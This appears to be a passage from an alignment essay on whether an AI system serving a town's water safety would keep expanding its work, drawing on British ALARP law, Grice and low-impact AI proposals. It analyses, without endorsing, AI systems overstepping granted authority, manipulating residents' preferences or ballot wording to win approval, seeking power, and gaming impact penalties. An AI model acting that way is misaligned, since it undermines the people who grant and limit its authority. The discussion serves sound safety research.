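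A rule about authority works only if the system recognizes what people have authorized. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving broader permission than they did. Those agents may have misunderstood their instructions, in which case a better model of what people wanted would have made them do less.

### When people keep saying yes

If the residents really want ever more safety, they may knowingly authorize it. In the off-switch game, Alice approves anything worth at least 0 to her. If filters are free and each one makes the water slightly safer, a council that reasons like Alice will approve every filter. At one filter a month, it would reach 99 filters in just over eight years, so requiring permission would only delay the same result.

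Even the slow pace might not last. After a few dozen meetings, the residents might pass a standing order letting the system do whatever makes the town safer. They would have good reasons, since the meetings are dull and the system has been right every time. Its authority would then have a limit only if their wants did, and the original argument would apply again.

But it matters that the residents chose this. The argument was meant to show that "enough" grows because the system understands people better, whereas here it grows because people gave the system more authority. If they had refused, the system could have gone on learning about them for decades without doing any more work. They can usually withdraw the authority too, although doing so becomes harder once they depend on what the system built, as Americans came to depend on cars.

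The town's consent doesn't remove every reason to limit the system. A system with a standing order to improve safety needs more power than one with an order for five filters, and an undetected flaw in it could do more damage. People downstream also never voted for it, and a good assistant would have to respect their claims however enthusiastic the town was.

Requiring a system to ask permission can also lead people to take more, because every request is an offer. If the system proposes one improvement after another, even Frankfurt's contented person may accept them all and end up with far more than they would have looked for. A rule that requires the system to ask doesn't limit how often it may ask. The residents could set that limit themselves, for example by having the system bring proposals once a year or only when somebody requests them.

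### When the system shapes the answer

A system that needs permission has a reason to influence the people who give it. Neth notes that Rob might change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and that a working off switch would not prevent this. Suppose the hotel's value to Alice could be anywhere from −40 to 60. Rob spends a week showing her pictures of rooftop pools, and the range becomes 0 to 100, so she will now agree to any booking. Asking her is worth 50 by her new preferences, up from 18, but only 10 by her old ones, because she no longer turns down the hotels she would have disliked.

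Whether Rob gains from the pictures therefore depends on which preferences its designers told it to serve. Using only Alice's old preferences would remove the incentive, but Rob would then ignore everything she later learned or came to care about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that designers need a way to separate legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones, and cites work suggesting that no obvious test exists. Telling the residents that there is lead in their pipes is clearly legitimate and inventing a lead scare clearly isn't, but a truthful report that mentions every danger and none of the costs is harder to classify.

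An accurate model of people makes this problem worse. If 45% of the residents would approve a plan described as a new treatment plant and 55% would approve the same plan described as protection for their children, a system that can predict both results effectively decides the vote when it chooses the wording. With the second wording, the residents would have authorized the plan and the system would have stayed within its authority, but the vote would have limited the system very little.

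The system's incentive to use such methods depends on the goal its designers gave it. If it tries to satisfy the residents' wants as far as its authority allows, any limit on that authority is an obstacle, which it could overcome by winning a vote. If it tries only to carry out the orders it has, it gains nothing by persuading anyone to give it more authority, since that would only bring more orders. The second goal suits the limited tasks Yudkowsky had in mind, but a system with that goal would not look for ways to help, which was much of the appeal of a model of wants. The residents could recover some of that help by letting the system suggest improvements and having someone else write the ballot.

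## The reply from proportion: doing no more than the task calls for

Suppose a resident tells the town's system to fix a dripping tap and do whatever the job needs, and she comes home to a new bathroom. It cost her nothing and she likes it better than the old one, but she may still think the system got the job wrong. People judge help partly by how well it fits the task, so an accurate model of them would represent overdoing a job as a fault, even when the result is good.

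This norm of *proportion* is compatible with premise 3, since the resident may always prefer a better bathroom to a worse one. It gives a reason to doubt premise 4, the claim that nothing else people want or accept stops the system earlier.

### Four screws or six

The philosopher Paul Grice wrote in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. He thought practical help worked the same way. If someone mending a car needs four screws, they expect a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

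Two spare screws do hardly any harm, so the example seems to show that people object to excess as such. But Grice had doubts about the "no more" half of his rule. He conceded that too much information might only waste time, but answered that it can also raise side issues or make listeners look for a point that isn't there. On this defense, excess is bad because it harms the listener, and a helper who could prevent that harm would do little wrong by doing more than the task calls for.

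Medicine's concern with overtreatment raises the same difficulty. In the usual example, a surgeon removes an old man's slow-growing prostate tumor, which would never have troubled him, and leaves him incontinent. The surgeon did too much, but people object to the harm. If a free and harmless pill had dissolved the tumor, few doctors would complain. Both norms are real, and an accurate model would include them, but they may weaken as help becomes cheaper and less harmful.

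### So far as is reasonably practicable

British safety law makes the norm more exact, because courts must decide when an employer has done enough. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The standard reading comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

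The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of this law, gives its inspectors two easy cases in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Between such extremes, an employer may have to take a precaution that costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE has no formula for how much more, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis reports rules of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station. Under these rules, costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

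HSE denies that this duty forces standards up continually or requires every possible precaution. If new evidence shows a hazard is smaller than people thought, its inspectors should accept weaker controls. Better knowledge of a hazard can therefore reduce what counts as enough.

However, the legal test only sets the point at which employers may stop. HSE lets firms exceed the standard, and some do. Fingleton (2025) complains in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the British prime minister, that nuclear regulators sometimes treat more safety as better and let firms keep adding it. The designers of one reactor added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. An AI system that learned about "enough" from safety law alone would learn a minimum, and would need something like Grice's "no more" to turn it into a maximum.

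Lawyers also disagree about the test. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that a Supreme Court judge called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law in 2011. Nail's law firm proposed asking only whether a measure is proportionate, and Fingleton recommended essentially the same test. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, if possible by the end of 2026.

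The wider reforms have moved slowly. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that a September assessment found significant progress on only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the drive for reform rests on assumption and plays down safety risks. An AI system told to be proportionate would have no agreed ratio to apply.

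### When effort becomes cheap

In the water example, the choice of ratio matters less than the price of effort. Let the benefit of x units of filtering be 1 − e^(−x), so that e^(−x) is the share of the original danger that remains. Let each unit cost k. A little more filtering is worth e^(−x) per unit, so a system that balances cost against benefit stops when

e^(−x) = k, or x = ln(1/k).

If the cost may be up to d times the benefit, the system stops at ln(d/k) instead. The table compares d = 1 with d = 10.

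| Cost of a unit, k | Stopping point, even balance | Danger left | Stopping point, tenfold ratio | Danger left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1% | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | 16.1 | 0.00001% |

Allowing the tenfold ratio adds 2.3 units whatever the price, while a hundredfold fall in cost adds 4.6. In practice the ratio probably adds less than 2.3, because HSE allows less disproportion when the risk is lower. Fingleton reports that in nuclear practice the ratio falls from 10 to 1 as a plant approaches the regulator's safety targets.

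The system obeys the norm at every moment, since it never takes a step that requires too much effort for what it achieves. But "enough" doubles when the effort required for each step falls to a hundredth of what it was, and it grows without limit as that effort approaches zero. If the benefit is log(1 + x), the same reduction in effort makes "enough" about a hundred times as large.

This growth does not depend on a better model of wants. The residents' utility function is the same in every row of the table, and only the price changes.

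Human institutions behave similarly, and HSE accepts that they should. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), good practice may change when technology improves or controls become cheaper. This is hard to object to in a single case. With an even balance, the town in the second row gets twice as much filtering as the town in the first row for about a fiftieth of the total price, and it would be odd to refuse that just to keep to the old amount. The concern is that the system makes the same calculation for roads, wiring, food and every other hazard, so when its effort becomes cheaper, all the stopping points move outward together.

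### Costs that might not fall

The stopping point would have an upper limit if some drawbacks of filtering stayed the same as k fell. Suppose each unit of filtering also does 0.005 of harm through noise, torn-up streets and land the town can no longer use for anything else. The system then stops at ln(1/(k + 0.005)), which is 4.2 units when k is 0.01. Even if effort becomes free and k falls to 0, it stops at 5.3 units.

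This is the most natural way to keep the limit, because the harm is real and a system that ignored it would have a poor model of its principals. Here a more accurate model leads the system to do less. But a capable system would also find ways to reduce the harm. If it learned to lay pipes silently and without digging, and the harm fell a hundredfold, the stopping point when effort is free would rise to 9.9 units.

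Lost options are harder to reduce, because a field under a treatment plant can't also be a park, however skilled the builder is. The system could keep some options open by choosing works that the town can later remove, but because those works close off fewer options, the balance would allow more of them.

The town's attention may stay scarce longer than anything else a project uses. Somebody has to understand what the system has built, check that it works and think about what it should do next. AI can shorten the reports, but people still have to read them, and an hour of their time becomes more valuable as they get richer. However, a system that is penalized for using attention will favor projects that nobody notices. To avoid this, designers would have to penalize it for unnoticed changes too, or require it to report them.

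The system also limits what it does for one town because other people have claims on the same resources. Fingleton compares a £100 million tunnel, built to shield about 300 bats from a new railway, with a £180,000 grant that funded a charity's horseshoe bat programs across the country. At one site in Devon, the programs safeguarded the habitat of more than 1,100 bats. The comparison is rough because the species differ, but it shows how much a project can spend when nobody considers what else the money could do.

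In the water example, a town with 4.6 units of filtering benefits from a little more at a rate of 0.01 per unit, while a neighboring town with none benefits at a rate of 1. A system that served both would add filtering in the neighboring town, and with 46 units to divide among ten such towns, it would give each of them 4.6. The first town's project stays small, but the system has ten times as much to do. Other people's needs therefore spread its work across more towns without limiting the total. Their objections are a better limit, because people downstream who don't want the town to take more of the river will still object when pumping is free.

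### A penalty for changing things

A designer could try to penalize large effects in general instead of listing every side effect people mind, because the list would be long and one omission could be disastrous. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Low impact* begins with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted brooms keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact system would fill the cauldron and affect as little else as possible. Yudkowsky hopes that "have fewer side effects" is simple enough for a machine to learn.

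Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the utility function

U = u − μR.

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. The intended u is bounded, with a value near the maximum fairly easy to reach, while R has no bound. A bound on utility does not stop a system that can make further gains without penalty, but in this design further gains come with further impact.

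The penalty also adds a deterrent that the water example lacked, one that doesn't weaken as filtering takes less effort. Suppose u is 1 − e^(−x), each unit of filtering has one unit of impact, and μ is 0.01. The system then stops at 4.6 units even if filtering takes no effort. If it learned to filter with half the impact per unit, it would go further, but only to 5.3 units. Somebody still has to choose μ. If it is too low, the penalty hardly matters, and if it is too high, the system does nothing except avoid having an impact.

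Measuring R is harder, because every action has some tiny effect on almost everything. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the future if the AI is switched on with the future if a chance fault keeps it off. One of their measures is how much the AI changes the probability of any combination of millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A system could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of these facts. Another measure is how much the AI matters according to a large set of utility functions, and they suggest including ones that people might actually have. A third is how much data about the future an observer would need to tell that the AI had been on.

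Yudkowsky describes several ways a penalty could go wrong. A system that cures cancer might kill people to keep the death rate where it was. A system might conclude that causing a hurricane adds nothing to its impact, since anything it does will eventually change the weather. Two systems with the same task might each count their own impact as almost zero, because the other would have done the work anyway.

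The wish to avoid side effects can also become insatiable. According to Fingleton, the developer of the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station has spent £700 million on protecting fish from its water intakes. The developer estimates that this will save about one salmon every 12 years, along with hundreds of other fish a year, most of them twaite shad. To get these numbers, it caught fish, injected them with tracking chips and put 96 sensors on the intakes. Its extremely precise model of the harm did not lead it to do less, because the courts had left little room for treating any harm as too small to matter.

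A penalty also has to allow the effects that people wanted from the task. If the task makes residents healthier, the system shouldn't try to prevent that change. Designers could exempt everything that follows from success, but if the system painted a car with self-replicating pink machines, their spread would be exempt too. People would object to that spread but not to the owner noticing the new color. A system that used this difference to decide what to exempt would be relying on human values, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

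Yudkowsky considers a substitute that doesn't mention values, in which the system allows only the typical consequences of a task. Most ways of painting a car lead the owner to notice, and only a few lead to a plague of machines, so the system would allow the first outcome but not the second. But when a system shuts down a nuclear plant, people want it to prevent a release of radiation even if a typical shutdown would cause one.

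He also suggests using an impact measure more modestly, to rank a plan's effects by size and show the large ones to the people in charge. This would suit the town, because nobody would have to tell the system whether residents care more about the trees on Main Street or the level of the river, as long as both were on the list.

### How much a modest system must know about values

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a system can recognize overreach without a nearly complete model of human values. Those who think it needs one argue that "large" and "dangerous" mean large and dangerous to people. Suppose a system calculates that its work has slightly shifted the Earth's balance, and that the planets' orbits will differ noticeably in a billion years. Killing everyone would be a trivial change by comparison, if change is measured by the mass displaced. A system that didn't know that hardly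 anyone cares about the orbits might sacrifice people to correct them. Every plan trades some effects against others, so the system has to know how much people care about each, including effects nobody has encountered before, and this requires learning most of what there is to learn about human values.

Their opponents agree that the system needs to know something about values but deny that it needs to know nearly everything. They imagine Alice telling an assistant to help as much as it can without doing anything she would find catastrophic, and adding that doing nothing is always fine when in doubt. Alternatively, she could ask the assistant to work out her preferences for every conceivable situation and then maximize them. A decent human assistant could follow the cautious instruction. A machine might learn what most people consider normal and uncontroversial by watching many videos, keep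 to that, and describe any doubtful choice to Alice so that she can decide.

One objection is that a powerful search for plans that pass a test of acceptability will find some that pass but are still terrible, much as a tax adviser finds schemes that satisfy every written rule. Another is that doing nothing isn't always safe. Defenders of the cautious assistant accept this, and would not put such an assistant in charge of a power grid. Running the waterworks is a similar job. If the chlorine runs out, a system that does nothing because every option looks doubtful could make the whole town ill.

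The cautious assistant seems feasible for ordinary kinds of excess. A system doesn't need a theory of human values to know that a dripping tap doesn't call for a new bathroom, because people have dealt with taps and plumbers for a long time. Custom is less help with things no one could do before. Hardly anyone has a view about how many filters are too many when adding another takes no effort, so the system would have the least guidance on the tasks where it could most easily keep adding more.

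Neither side gives designers a reason to keep an AI system's model of what people want crude. Even a cautious assistant has to know what people would consider going too far, and a system that knew less about this would overreach more often.

### Limits that someone sets in advance

The town could also give the system a fixed budget. Residents can check a budget easily, and it works even if the system's judgment about wants and side effects is poor. But a budget in money allows more effort as effort becomes cheaper. At a cost of 0.01 per unit, a budget of 0.05 pays for five units, and at 0.0001 it pays for 500. A time limit has the same weakness if the system gets faster. A limit on the number of filters or the area of land doesn't have this problem.

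Any fixed budget may also stop the system too soon. British regulators don't accept a lack of money as an excuse, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) doesn't consider whether a firm can afford a precaution. A town that stopped at two filters because its budget ran out might leave residents in serious danger.

Designers could limit what the system is able to do. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a system with limited tasks may need only limited powers, but Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains why limiting them is difficult. More power helps with almost any goal, so a system will keep finding reasons to acquire it, and designers would have to counter those reasons everywhere. A general system also doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't turn one down on its own. It may be easier to limit the system's reach from outside, for example by giving it no control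 over machinery beyond the waterworks.

A fixed level of acceptable risk comes closer to a limit that does not depend on price. Fingleton describes HSE's framework as treating a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as "broadly acceptable" for a member of the public. Below that level, HSE may leave a firm alone if further improvements would be small, although the legal duty remains. Fingleton wants the government to go further and direct nuclear regulators to treat such risks as low enough unless there are strong reasons not to.

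If the town has 10,000 residents and its water kills one of them a year, each resident faces a yearly risk of one in 10,000. Reaching one in a million takes a hundredfold reduction, or 4.6 units of filtering, whatever a unit costs. If the town stops there when it could afford 9.2 units, it loses about one life a century that the extra filtering would have saved. Across 10,000 such towns, almost free filters could have saved about 100 lives a year, even though the loss in any one town may seem acceptable for the sake of a smaller system.

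People can move even this kind of limit. Regulators combined the one-in-a-million figure with a standard estimate of radiation risk to set a target dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. In 2006 regulators lowered several dose targets because doses in the industry had been falling, although their estimates of the risk had not changed much. Fingleton finds a similar pattern in design, where the latest plant can become the standard for the next one. ONR has since begun revising the principles that contain the targets, and *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

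This pattern can occur even if costs don't fall and people's wants don't change. It is a particular danger for a system that learns what is proportionate from current practice. If the town's system ran the best waterworks in the country and took its standards from the best waterworks, each improvement it made would become the minimum it had to meet next.

The town could prevent this by letting only its residents revise the limit. The system might calculate that cheaper filters now justify nine units and tell them so, but it would keep to five until they changed the limit. HSE has a comparable rule for its inspectors, who may not enforce a stricter standard just because a few employers have adopted it. HSE must first evaluate the standard and recognize it as good practice. The town's rule would separate the system's performance from its target without requiring anyone to solve the problem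 of measuring impact.

Its weakness is that residents may raise the limit whenever the system turns out to be capable of more, just as human regulators lowered the dose targets. They could guard against this by requiring a reason for each increase, such as evidence that the water is more dangerous than they thought. That rule would have blocked the 2006 changes, but it would also stop residents from buying more safety simply because it had become almost free, which they might reasonably want to do.
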